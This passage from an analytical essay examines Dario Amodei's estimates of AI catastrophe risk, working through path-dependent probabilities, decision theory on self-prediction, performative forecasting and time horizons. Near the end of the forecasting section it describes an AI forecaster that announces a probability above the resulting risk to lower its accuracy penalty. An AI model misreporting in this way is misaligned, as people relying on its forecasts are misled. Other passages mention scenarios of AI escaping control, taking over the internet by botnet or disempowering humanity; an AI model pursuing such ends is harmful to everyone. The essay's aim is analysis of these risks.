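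Amodei also wrote that he had already rejected the dice metaphor when he was deciding whether to work in AI, long before Anthropic existed. If he remembers this correctly, he gave his single-number estimates in 2023 and 2025 while believing that people's choices would determine the risk. The estimates are consistent with that belief if they were overall forecasts.

### Too fast, well paced and too slow

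Amodei described at least two ways of going wrong. He called building AI too fast "reckless". He told Cooper that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge of the technology, and that this would make the probability of things going wrong "very high". On this account, the risk is lowest at a pace between the two.

Who else slows down matters as much as how fast companies develop AI. A two-year delay by both American and Chinese companies would not change who leads, but a delay by American companies alone might put an authoritarian government ahead. Amodei's second and third steps, along with the limits on chip exports, are meant to prevent this. In September he thought that coordinated pacing could give companies time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

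He gave the same reason in November for calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Others wanted to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". If only one country banned it, the result would be the one Amodei expects from moving too slowly, with the technology going to others. A ban that every country kept would avoid this, and he objects to it mainly because he doubts it can happen and because people would lose the benefits.

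Amodei wrote that the industry has to steer in the right direction as well as slow down, and a company that moves at a suitable pace but trains its models carelessly would still be on a wrong path.

### What the paths imply about a single number

In the simple case of one right path and one wrong one, the law of total probability combines the risks on each into an overall forecast. Write w for the chance that the world takes the wrong path, r for the risk of catastrophe on the right path and h for the higher risk on the wrong path. Then

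overall risk = (1 − w) × r + w × h

Very different beliefs can produce the same total, as in these invented examples. The first reuses the earlier numbers for adequate and inadequate safety efforts.

| Chance of right path / wrong path | Risk on right path | Risk on wrong path | Calculation | Overall risk | Reduction if the right path were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 percent | 10 percent | 60 percent | 0.07 + 0.18 | 25 percent | 15 points |
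| 50 / 50 percent | 5 percent | 45 percent | 0.025 + 0.225 | 25 percent | 20 points |
| 90 / 10 percent | 20 percent | 70 percent | 0.18 + 0.07 | 25 percent | 5 points |

The middle row fits what Amodei said in 2026 better than the last row does. Someone with the beliefs in the middle row thinks the world is as likely as not to choose badly. The last row is for someone who expects the world to choose well but still thinks AI is dangerous. That doesn't fit what Amodei said, because 20 percent is not "very low".

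The equation can also be turned round to find the chance of taking the wrong path:

w = (overall risk − r) / (h − r)

If the overall risk is 25 percent and good choices would cut it to 2 percent, one possible reading of "very small", then the chance that the world doesn't make those choices must be at least 0.23 / 0.98, or about 23.5 percent. That minimum assumes that failing to make them always leads to catastrophe. If it led to catastrophe only half the time, the chance would have to be 0.23 / 0.48, or about 48 percent.

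This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a number from September 2025 with statements from September and November 2026, and the 2 percent is invented. The outcome described also varied, from things going "really, really badly" to "something going wrong". If the overall risk is 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's 2023 range, the lowest possible chance of a wrong path falls to about 8 percent.

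Adding the third branch shows why he worries about overshooting. Let the chances of going too fast, at a good pace and too slowly be 30, 50 and 20 percent, with risks of 50, 4 and 40 percent. The overall risk is

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.25

Suppose a new law cuts the chance of going too fast from 30 to 10 percent. If the 20 points all move to the well-paced branch, the overall risk falls to about 16 percent. If they all move to the too-slow branch, because other countries don't follow, it falls only to 23 percent. In that second case, the law would raise the overall risk if going too slowly were more dangerous than going too fast. Amodei has not said which he thinks is more dangerous, although "very high" is stronger than the phrase he used for the wrong paths in general.

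### How safe the right path is

The most important claim in the 2026 texts may be that a path with very little risk exists. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agreed that careless developers could make the risks much worse, and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems. But he thought Amodei had to believe that good management and moderate caution would be enough, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz considered even the standard that Anthropic wants others to race towards "woefully inadequate".

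The mathematician Olle Häggström made the same objection by comparing Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he said that 50 had been too generous and 85 was more accurate. He was reacting to Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. If there are six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström assumed, the waits would total 84 days. That is far less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, though Amodei called the 14 days a first small step.

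The metaphor leaves out why Amodei wants the time. He thinks that studying current models will teach researchers how AI systems go wrong, which is like the fog thinning as the car slows down. Häggström's conclusion follows if the fog stays just as thick. Whether researchers would learn enough in a year or two is an empirical question, and Amodei's description of today's models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" doesn't settle it.

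The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. In the example of Ada and Ben, going ahead in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, where nobody can control a very capable system, carries an 80 percent risk. With that figure, Amodei could put the total risk on the right path at 2 percent only if he gave the pessimistic scenario a probability of at most 2.5 percent (0.02 / 0.80). Ada gives it 20 percent, so she would put the risk on the right path at 16 percent or more.

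He could avoid this if the right path includes finding out that the problem is hopeless and stopping in time. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But according to the company's 2023 account, Anthropic might discover this only once very powerful systems exist. And if Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would keep building, which Amodei himself considers a reason not to stop.

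If the critics are right, the effect on the overall risk is large. In the three-branch example, raising the risk on the well-paced branch from 4 to 30 percent increases the overall risk from 25 to 38 percent, even though bad choices are no more likely.

### The missing probabilities

When Cooper asked for a percentage, Amodei described different paths instead. A listener could fairly object that he had withheld the number. If the risk is 2 percent on the right path and 50 percent on the wrong one, the overall risk is about 7 percent when the wrong path has a 10 percent chance, and about 40 percent when it has an 80 percent chance. Most people have almost no influence over which path the world takes, so they need the overall figure to decide whether to let companies build the technology at all.

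An account that makes risk depend on choices is also hard to prove wrong, because Amodei can attribute a good outcome to the right choices and a catastrophe to the wrong ones. His 2026 essays reduce this problem by stating the conditions in advance in some detail, but people could still easily disagree afterwards about whether the world acted "carefully" or made "the right choices".

The objection here is that Amodei didn't say how likely the world is to take the right path. Mowshowitz, Häggström and Casar criticized the essays on other grounds. Mowshowitz came closest to this objection when he complained that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, but his point was that Amodei had not supported the claim that risk is low on the right path.

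Still, the risks on each path are more useful than a single number for deciding what to do. A legislator who hears only "25 percent" can't tell whether a law that guaranteed the right path would lower the risk by 20 points or by 5, as in the table. A single number can also make people passive. Amodei made this point in his remark about the roll of the dice, and he told Cooper that he wanted to focus on people's ability to choose. In January he had called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

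This is a good reason to discuss paths, but it only weakly justifies leaving out the total, since a forecaster can give both, as Ord nearly did with his two estimates of existential risk. The reply would also be stronger with numbers. If the risk is "very low" on one path and "even higher" than 10 percent on another, the legislator can't judge whether the benefits of a year's delay outweigh its drawbacks, because the gap could be 10 points or 90.

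Most of the choices in Amodei's account belong to rival companies, legislators and foreign governments, though he may find it awkward to put odds on what his own company will do. He had already told Cooper that attempts to get the others to cooperate might fail.

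## Whether someone who shapes the outcome can give one probability for it

Amodei objected to the picture of "cosmic dice" because people's actions can change the risk from AI. If the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on Anthropic's decisions, a single probability for it seems to require a probability that Anthropic will decide well, and Amodei makes many of those decisions himself. Some philosophers think a person can't sensibly assign a probability to a choice she is still making. If they are right, Amodei may not have been justified in giving a single figure.

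### Deliberation and prediction

This thesis is usually called "deliberation crowds out prediction", and its best-known defender was the American philosopher Isaac Levi. Wolfgang Spohn gave an early version in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), arguing that a good model of a decision contains no probabilities for the acts the decision-maker is choosing between. By an act he meant something the model treats as completely under her control.

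Spohn's simplest argument was that such probabilities are of no use in making a decision. A chief executive deciding whether to delay a new AI model by a year needs to know what is likely to happen if she delays, what is likely to happen if she doesn't, and how much she would like each result. If a colleague tells her that she is 70 percent likely to delay, that gives her no reason to do it.

Spohn knew that people do talk about their own acts in this way. He might say that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. But he took that as a forecast about his circumstances, meaning that he didn't expect warm weather or an offer of 1,000 marks for wearing them. He thought the remark was out of place once he had to decide what to put on.

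He also argued from bets, the standard way of measuring subjective probability. Suppose someone offers the chief executive a ticket that pays a dollar if she delays. If she already wants to delay, she should buy it at 60 cents for a 40-cent profit, and she should still buy it at 99 cents. If she would rather not delay, a 40-cent profit won't change her mind, but a large enough prize would, and then she would buy the ticket and delay. The price she will pay depends on what she wants and how much she could gain, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to delay.

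Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, used a bet like this in a longer argument that a person should have no probabilities for her options while she deliberates. He assumed that her degree of belief equals the price she would pay for the bet. An executive who prefers to delay would pay anything up to a dollar, so she must be certain that she will delay. He also assumed that someone who is deliberating considers each of her options a serious possibility. If the executive is certain that she will delay, releasing the model on time was never an option for her. But Levi thought that principles of rational choice must sometimes reject an open option, and here they would have none to reject. He granted that having such probabilities need not be contradictory, but called them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

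The weak point is the premise that the strength of a person's belief equals the price at which they would bet on it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he would lie awake worrying. The bet would change the confidence it is meant to measure. A bet on one's own choice also does this, so the failure of such a bet doesn't prove that the person had no belief about what they would choose.

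Hájek also denies that a rational person must be certain of choosing the best option. Such a person may not have worked out yet which option is best, and may doubt that she will act sensibly when the time comes. For example, someone weighing offers from two universities might hear that one has raised its salary by $10,000. She would naturally think she is now more likely to take that job, even though she hasn't decided.

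The philosopher James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002, and *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes him at length. Joyce thought the trouble with bets made probabilities for acts hard to measure but not incoherent. In his view, a person's beliefs about her own decisions are unusual because they can make themselves true. As delaying comes to look better, the executive grows more confident that she will decide to delay. That confidence is itself evidence that she will, and once she is certain, she has decided. But Joyce agreed with his opponents that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and he thought that someone still deciding is entitled to ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

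Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, since what Joyce calls a belief about one's decision is, to Levi's side, an intention being formed. That seems a fair reading of Joyce, but Hájek's disagreement is about more than words, because he thinks a person's past choices are good evidence about the one she is making now. The argument from uselessness is stronger than the argument from bets, but it applies to someone deciding what to do. A person who wants to know how much danger the world is in can use the probability that a company will act well, even if the company is her own.

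### What the thesis would remove from Amodei's estimate

Even if Levi and Spohn are right, their thesis covers only choices that a person is making now. Liu and Price note that Frank Ramsey accepted that people can treat their future conduct as a factual question, as when someone asks "Shall I be able to keep it up?" Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also argues for limiting the thesis to acts that the person can perform now. Hansson, in *Uncertainty and Control*, thinks it sensible for someone who doesn't yet control her later choices to plan for the various ways she may act. So in October 2023 Amodei could have put a probability on what Anthropic would do in 2027, under pressures that he couldn't yet foresee.

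There is still something odd about a chief executive announcing a 30 percent chance that his company will cut corners. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who is about to gamble away a windfall. He agrees that there are better uses for the money, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same. His forecast may be accurate, but he is speculating about something that is up to him. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, discusses what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. If Amodei's estimate assumed that Anthropic would keep its promises, it included a prediction of this kind, and few listeners would find that strange.

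Under the thesis, Amodei can also assign probabilities to things he doesn't decide, such as how OpenAI or a Chinese company will behave, whether Congress passes a law, and how hard alignment is.

But Spohn drew a consequence that reaches further than a person's own acts. Someone who has no probability for an act, he argued, can't have an unconditional probability for anything that depends on it, because the second would reveal the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amodei is deciding whether to delay a model, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 22 percent if Anthropic delays and 27 percent if it doesn't. If he also says that the overall risk is 25 percent, anyone can work out how likely he thinks he is to delay:

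(0.27 − 0.25) / (0.27 − 0.22) = 0.40

Spohn's principle rules out the 40 percent, and so it rules out the 25 percent too.

Amodei would still have the 22 and 27 percent estimates. Each already averages over what rivals and governments might do and how hard alignment might be, so each is conditional only on his own decision. Any overall figure would have to lie between them. So even in its strictest form, the thesis would only replace his single number with a five-point range until he decided.

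Hájek counts this spread as a reason to reject the thesis. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis were true, he could have no opinion while deliberating about how likely she is to worry, which seems absurd.

The width of the range depends on how much Amodei's choices matter, and his "Race to the Top" argument implies that they matter a good deal. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A delay that other companies copied might lower the risk from 35 percent to 15, and a single estimate would then leave out a 20-point difference that he could influence.

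Levi and Spohn have no objection to other people assigning probabilities to what Amodei will do, so a legislator can still give one figure for the whole risk.

### Conditioning and intervening

The 22 and 27 percent are estimates of what would result from delaying or not delaying. An ordinary conditional probability instead describes what an observer should expect after learning that a company has delayed.

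Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous. The developer can usually tell which models are dangerous, so it delays 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. Safe models never cause a catastrophe, and a dangerous model causes one 50 percent of the time if released on schedule and 30 percent of the time if delayed.

| | Delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after learning what the company chose (conditioning) | 0.054 / 0.26 = 21 percent | 0.010 / 0.74 = 1 percent |
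| Risk if a law makes the choice for every model (intervening) | 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent | 0.20 × 0.50 = 10 percent |

Learning of a delay is bad news because it suggests that the company has found something wrong. But delaying lowers the risk, so someone who read the first row as advice would do the opposite of what is safe. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference by writing P(C|do(delay)) for the risk when someone causes the delay. Liu and Price quote him, via Joyce, as saying that actions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey".

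When Amodei says that the right choices can make the risk very small, he is talking about intervening. "The risk if present safety efforts continue" could mean the risk if someone made those efforts continue, or the risk in the futures where they do continue. These may differ, because companies may keep up their efforts mainly in futures where alignment turns out to be manageable and the work is cheap. If so, those futures would be safer partly for reasons unrelated to effort, and a law that forced every company to keep working would achieve less than a comparison of the estimates for futures with and without continued efforts suggests.

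### Forecasts that change the risk

Announcing a probability is also an act, and it can change the risk. Suppose that a well-known forecaster's announcement of p makes the true risk

R(p) = 0.40 − 0.6p

because a higher figure frightens people into taking more care. (Above two thirds the formula would give a negative risk, so let the risk be zero from there on.) If she announces 10 percent, people relax and the risk turns out to be 34 percent. If she corrects herself to 34 percent, they take fright and it falls to about 20. Only one announcement is still true after people have reacted to it, and she can find it by setting the announcement equal to the risk:

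p = 0.40 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.40 and p = 0.25

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

In the mid-20th century, some social scientists doubted that a public prediction about people could be correct if those people heard it and reacted. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in another paper that year, answered them with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied a market price that depends on the price suppliers expect, and Simon studied election polls that change how people vote. In both cases, a correct public prediction exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and the quantities stay within bounds.

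If announcing a single probability affects the risk, there is still at least one correct figure a forecaster could announce, provided the risk changes without jumps as the announced figure rises. The resulting risk minus the announced figure can't be negative if she announces zero, because no risk is below zero, and it can't be positive if she announces 100 percent, because no risk is above that. The difference must therefore equal zero for some announced figure, which then matches the risk.

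If the risk changes abruptly at some announced figure, there may be no correct figure to announce. Suppose governments act only if the announced figure is 20 percent or more, and that by acting they cut the risk from 30 to 10 percent. Every announcement below 20 percent is then too low, and every announcement from 20 percent up is too high. This is true even if the forecaster knows exactly how governments will react. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) has a similar case in which one person, Bob, defies any prediction he sees.

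If the threshold for government action is uncertain, there can again be an estimate that stays correct after it is announced. If the chance that governments act rises steadily from zero at an announced risk of 10 percent to certainty at 30 percent, announcing 20 percent gives an even chance of action. With a risk of 10 percent if they act and 30 percent if they don't, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 20 percent, which matches the announced estimate.

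Even if a self-confirming figure exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe her. If they react half as strongly as in the first example, so that the risk is 0.40 − 0.3p, the self-confirming figure is about 31 percent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, was more pessimistic about markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

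The same problem arises in machine learning. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied such cases in "Performative Prediction" (2020). They called a model stable if it is still the best one for the data that its own use produces, and they showed that repeated retraining can reach a stable model if, among other conditions, the data don't change too much in response to the model. Similarly, if the forecaster in the first example starts at 10 percent and keeps correcting herself, her estimates go to 34, 20, 28 and 23 percent, and approach 25. If people reacted twice as strongly, with a risk of 0.55 − 1.2p, the fixed point would still be 25 percent, but her corrections would at first take her further and further from it.

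Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, discuss an AI forecaster that is scored for accuracy and can influence the world through its predictions. Even such a forecaster may do better by announcing a probability that differs from the resulting risk, as the title of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* indicates. A common rule penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. If the risk is 0.40 − 0.6p, where p is the announced probability, the smallest expected penalty comes from announcing about 32 percent, although announcing 25 percent would match the resulting risk. The higher announcement lowers the risk to about 21 percent, which makes the result easier to predict, and this outweighs the penalty for announcing a figure 11 points too high. A forecaster who mainly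 wanted to prevent the catastrophe would have reason to announce an even higher figure.

Alarm could also increase the risk. Palacio-Vera uses "trackers" for people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. A company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is behaving like a tracker. If a frightening forecast set off a race of this kind, the risk might be 0.10 + 0.6p. Announcing 10 percent would then produce a risk of 16 percent, and the only announced figure that matched the resulting risk would again be 25 percent. A forecast of 25 percent could therefore be accurate whether the warning reduces the risk or increases it.

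In the quoted remarks from 2023 and 2025, Amodei did not discuss how stating his figures might affect the risk. The effect of a single interview is probably tiny. If every 10 percentage points he added to his stated estimate lowered the risk by 0.1 points, saying 10 percent instead of 25 would raise the risk by 0.15 points, far less than the 15-point width of the range he gave Bartlett.

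## What period the figures cover

The examples so far have considered whether an AI catastrophe happens, but not when. A 25 percent chance by 2030 is a very different forecast from a 25 percent chance by 2100. Someone who believed the 2100 figure could sensibly keep paying into a pension, but the 2030 figure might lead them to rethink the next few years of their life.

A forecast's time horizon is the period within which the event must happen for the forecast to count as right. Amodei did not state one in 2023 or 2025, and three time horizons are plausible.

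Amodei may not have had an end date in mind, in which case his figure is the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe. Nobody could show that such a forecast had failed, because a catastrophe could still happen later.

Amodei may have been thinking of the transition to powerful AI. This would start when AI systems become able to do civilisation-scale damage, and end when people have either brought them under reliable control or failed to do so. Christiano's 2023 estimates use this type of period, covering the ten years after someone builds powerful AI.

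He may instead have meant a fixed period, such as the next decade or the years to 2030. Only a forecast with a fixed period can be checked on a date known in advance.

Amodei's estimates may depend little on which horizon he had in mind. If powerful AI arrives in about 2027 and the danger passes within ten years, almost all of the risk falls before 2037. The horizon would matter more if powerful AI arrived late or the danger lasted for generations.

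### "Through 2030"

If the "Through 2030" in the podcast episode's title applied to the 10 to 25 percent, the range covered a little over seven years.

The quoted sentence doesn't mention that year, and the chapter list for the Logan Bartlett Show episode suggests that the dated predictions came in a different part of the interview. The chapter "2024 AI Predictions" starts at 1:21:50 and lasts twelve minutes, and a chapter on open-source models separates it from "Probability of AI Catastrophe". The title probably refers to the industry forecasts.

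One of the two men could have mentioned a year in passing without it appearing in the chapter titles. But a chance of up to one in four of disaster for civilisation within seven years would have been the most newsworthy claim in the episode, and even Blaze Media, whose headline exaggerated the outcome, gave no deadline.

### Room for "too early to tell"

Amodei's wording is another clue to the period his figures cover. A forecast with a deadline has to allow for three results, because by the end of 2030 AI might have gone badly, it might have gone well, or it might be too early to tell. Suppose a forecaster gives these 15, 45 and 40 percent. Her 15 percent for a bad result becomes 25 percent, and her 45 percent for a good one becomes 75 percent, only if she leaves out the undecided cases (0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 and 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75).

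Amodei's two percentages in 2025 added up to 100, so they left no chance that it would be too early to tell. If the deadline was 2030, he was certain that the outcome would be settled within about five years. He is more optimistic than most people about the speed of progress, but he doesn't seem to expect the benefits that quickly. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", or between 2031 and 2036. The percentages therefore fit a forecast of the eventual outcome better than one with a short deadline.

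One remark on stage is weak evidence for this conclusion. Amodei left out middling outcomes, such as mass unemployment, which he had discussed in the same interview. If he ignored those to give a simple answer, he could have ignored the undecided cases too.

People also divide the future into a good and a bad outcome when they have a limited period in mind. A surgeon who says that an operation has a 10 percent chance of going wrong and a 90 percent chance of going fine means the operation and the recovery, not the rest of the patient's life, and she doesn't need to say so. Amodei's two percentages would make sense in the same way if he was thinking of the transition to powerful AI. So the wording is some evidence against a short deadline, but we can't tell from it whether he meant the transition or had no end date in mind.

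His 2023 remark gives a similar result. He put 75 to 90 percent on the chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". If the deadline was 2030, he was at least 75 percent sure that someone would develop the technology by then, and he left no room for it to arrive later. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had been much less definite. It said an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions could start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". Amodei may have been more confident than his company was in public, or he may have used "this technology" to mean AI in general, in which case we can infer little about timing from "developed".

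### The dates Amodei did give

Amodei has often put dates on what AI will be able to do, but he gave no date for the long-term risks, including existential risk, when he spoke at the Fortune conference in July 2023. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported that Amodei sorted the risks into three groups. The short-term risks, bias and misinformation, were already present. The medium-term risk, which he expected "in a couple years", was that people would do "very bad things" with models that had become better at science, engineering and biology. The long-term risk was that models would gain agency, meaning that they could act through a robot or on the internet, and would become hard to stop or control. He put existential risk at the extreme end of this third group.

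His estimate of "maybe 10% or 20%" came from the same conversation. If he mainly meant existential risk, he was estimating the only group of risks that he tied to a property of the models rather than to a number of years. If "this will go wrong" also included someone using a model to make a biological weapon, part of the risk would begin around 2025.

By the summer of 2026, AI agents were acting on the internet well enough to attack another company's systems. Amodei had described that ability as a long-term matter about three years earlier. The catastrophe at the extreme end of the scale has not happened.

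In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* whether he could predict when a model would gain a particular ability. Amodei said he found it difficult to be precise about dates because a model's average error at predicting text falls very smoothly as developers add computing power, but specific abilities can appear abruptly. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to predict than one particular day. He also said his forecast of continued progress depended on whether people slowed down for safety or regulatory reasons, then set that possibility aside. So at least some of his dates describe how fast AI will advance if nobody holds it back, although by September 2026 he was asking everyone to hold it back.

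Other dates come from extending a trend. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described models that had advanced from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate and were starting to reach PhD level, with about a year between each. In January 2026 he dated his imagined "country of geniuses" to "~2027". In the passage that Axios quoted, he gave it 50 million people and called its arrival a dangerous situation. The date is for the beginning of the danger, and he didn't say how long it would last.

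*The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that contains this passage, may be the best evidence that the figures cover the transition. Amodei opens it with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Adolescence is a phase that ends. If Amodei already thought of AI risk this way in 2023 and 2025, his figures were the chance of not surviving that phase. But he published the essay more than two years after the podcast.

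His most urgent date is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He worried that "in 6–12 months", or between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is less than one percent of what the world economy produces in a year and well short of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. He added that the damage could keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails, but gave no date for that.

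### From a capability to a catastrophe

These dates are for a capability, which may exist for decades without causing a catastrophe, so combining them with the 25 percent doesn't show that Amodei expects a one in four chance of catastrophe in about 2027. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other's cities from around 1960, and the United States and Russia still do, but there has been no nuclear war.

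After an AI system becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, several things still have to happen before it causes one. Someone has to run the system with enough freedom to act. It has to try to do harm, or someone has to direct it to. The safeguards have to fail, and the damage has to spread faster than people can contain it. Any of these might take years or never happen.

The delay between the arrival of powerful AI and a catastrophe can alone greatly change a dated forecast. Suppose that powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and that the total risk is 25 percent. If any catastrophe would come within three years, the chance of one by the end of 2030 is 25 percent. If it would be equally likely to come in any of the twenty years after arrival, that chance is 0.25 × 3/20, or just under 4 percent.

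A catastrophe could also come before powerful AI does. Amodei's 2023 estimate included conflict between nation states, and a government might attack because it expects a rival to have powerful AI in a year.

It can also be hard to say when a catastrophe has happened. In September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He also wrote, in a post quoted by Axios, that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, "most people could die". The loss of control and the deaths could be years apart. If people lost control in 2031 and most of the deaths came in 2040, a forecast of extinction by 2035 would have been wrong, but a forecast of irreversible disaster by 2035 would have been right, even if hardly anyone noticed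 the disaster at the time. "Things go really, really badly" could refer to either the loss of control or the deaths.

### Coxon's warning about the end of the decade

Jacob Coxon did give a date when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quoted him as adding that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that he heard executives express their fear in private. Coxon had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

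Coxon's deadline was only about four years away, but he said "could" without giving a probability. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent could both agree with his sentence.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon but used a different period. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at over 10 percent within the next decade, which runs to September 2036. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly, but the summary above it gave more than 10 percent for "this decade". If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years means about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030, so the summary's figure was more than double what Hubinger's estimate implies for that period.

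International Business Times also attributed Coxon's date to Amodei. According to its headline, he told Cooper of his fear that AI might threaten humanity "This Decade", but the article doesn't quote him giving that date. Amodei did tell Cooper that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but Cooper's question, as other outlets quoted it, didn't mention a date. Amodei may well share Coxon's timetable, but his answer doesn't commit him to it, and it doesn't establish what period his estimate from a year earlier covers.

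### Turning a total into a yearly risk

The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It lets us compare forecasts that cover different periods.

Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year and call it h. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. A total risk of 25 percent means that this chance is 75 percent, so

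(1 − h)^n = 0.75, and h = 1 − 0.75^(1/n)

A 25 percent risk over ten years works out to 2.8 percent a year. Dividing 25 by 10 gives 2.5 percent, which is slightly too low because the risk in each later year applies only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

| Period | Yearly risk if the total is 25 percent | Chance of catastrophe in the first five years | Yearly risk if the total is 10 percent |
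|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.6 percent | 25 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 10 years | 2.8 percent | 13 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 25 years | 1.1 percent | 5.6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 75 years | 0.4 percent | 1.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

The third column applies to a total risk of 25 percent. In that column, the risk over the next five years ranges from 1.9 to 25 percent, depending only on the period Amodei had in mind. The ambiguity about safety efforts makes a smaller difference in most of the examples above.

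A forecast with no end date can't go in the table. If the yearly risk stayed at 2.8 percent, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be 94 percent, and it would approach certainty after that. So anyone who puts the eventual risk at 25 percent must expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero. That could happen because people learn to control AI, for instance, or because well-behaved AI systems help defend against dangerous ones. An eventual forecast is therefore similar to a forecast for the transition, and differs only by the risk that remains afterwards.

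A constant rate is therefore a poor description of what Amodei expects. It suits a danger like a large asteroid, which is about as likely to hit the Earth next year as in any other year. The risk from powerful AI is small while the systems are weak, grows as they become more capable, and shrinks again if safety work catches up. An invented example has yearly risks of 1, 4, 8, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1 percent over eight years, and none afterwards. The chance of getting through all eight years is

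0.99 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.75

so the total risk is again 25 percent. More than half of it falls in the third and fourth years. With a constant rate over the same eight years, only about a quarter of it would.

This matters for judging a slowdown. Suppose companies delay powerful AI by two years but learn nothing in that time, so the same eight years of risk start later. The chance of a catastrophe within the next four years falls from 19 percent to 5 percent, so a forecast with a fixed end date would make the delay look successful, even though the eventual risk is still 25 percent. Amodei's argument for pacing depends on using the extra time to advance alignment, and only a forecast that covers the whole transition would show whether this had worked.

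His statements best fit the transition to powerful AI, though the evidence is indirect and the clearest evidence dates from 2026. If the figures do cover that transition, and powerful AI arrives in about 2027, most of the risk would fall in the late 2020s and the 2030s. The figures would still not be a forecast for 2030, and if powerful AI took longer to build, the whole period would shift later.

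### Estimates that come with a date

Several well-known estimates do have a stated period. Those from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the probability depends on the period covered.

In a report of 2021, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

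0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

The 2070 deadline mainly affects the 0.65, his probability that building the relevant kind of AI would be possible and affordable by then. If he had dropped the deadline, assumed that such AI would certainly become possible and affordable eventually, and kept the other five numbers, his answer would have risen from about 5 to about 8 percent. He later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent for other reasons.

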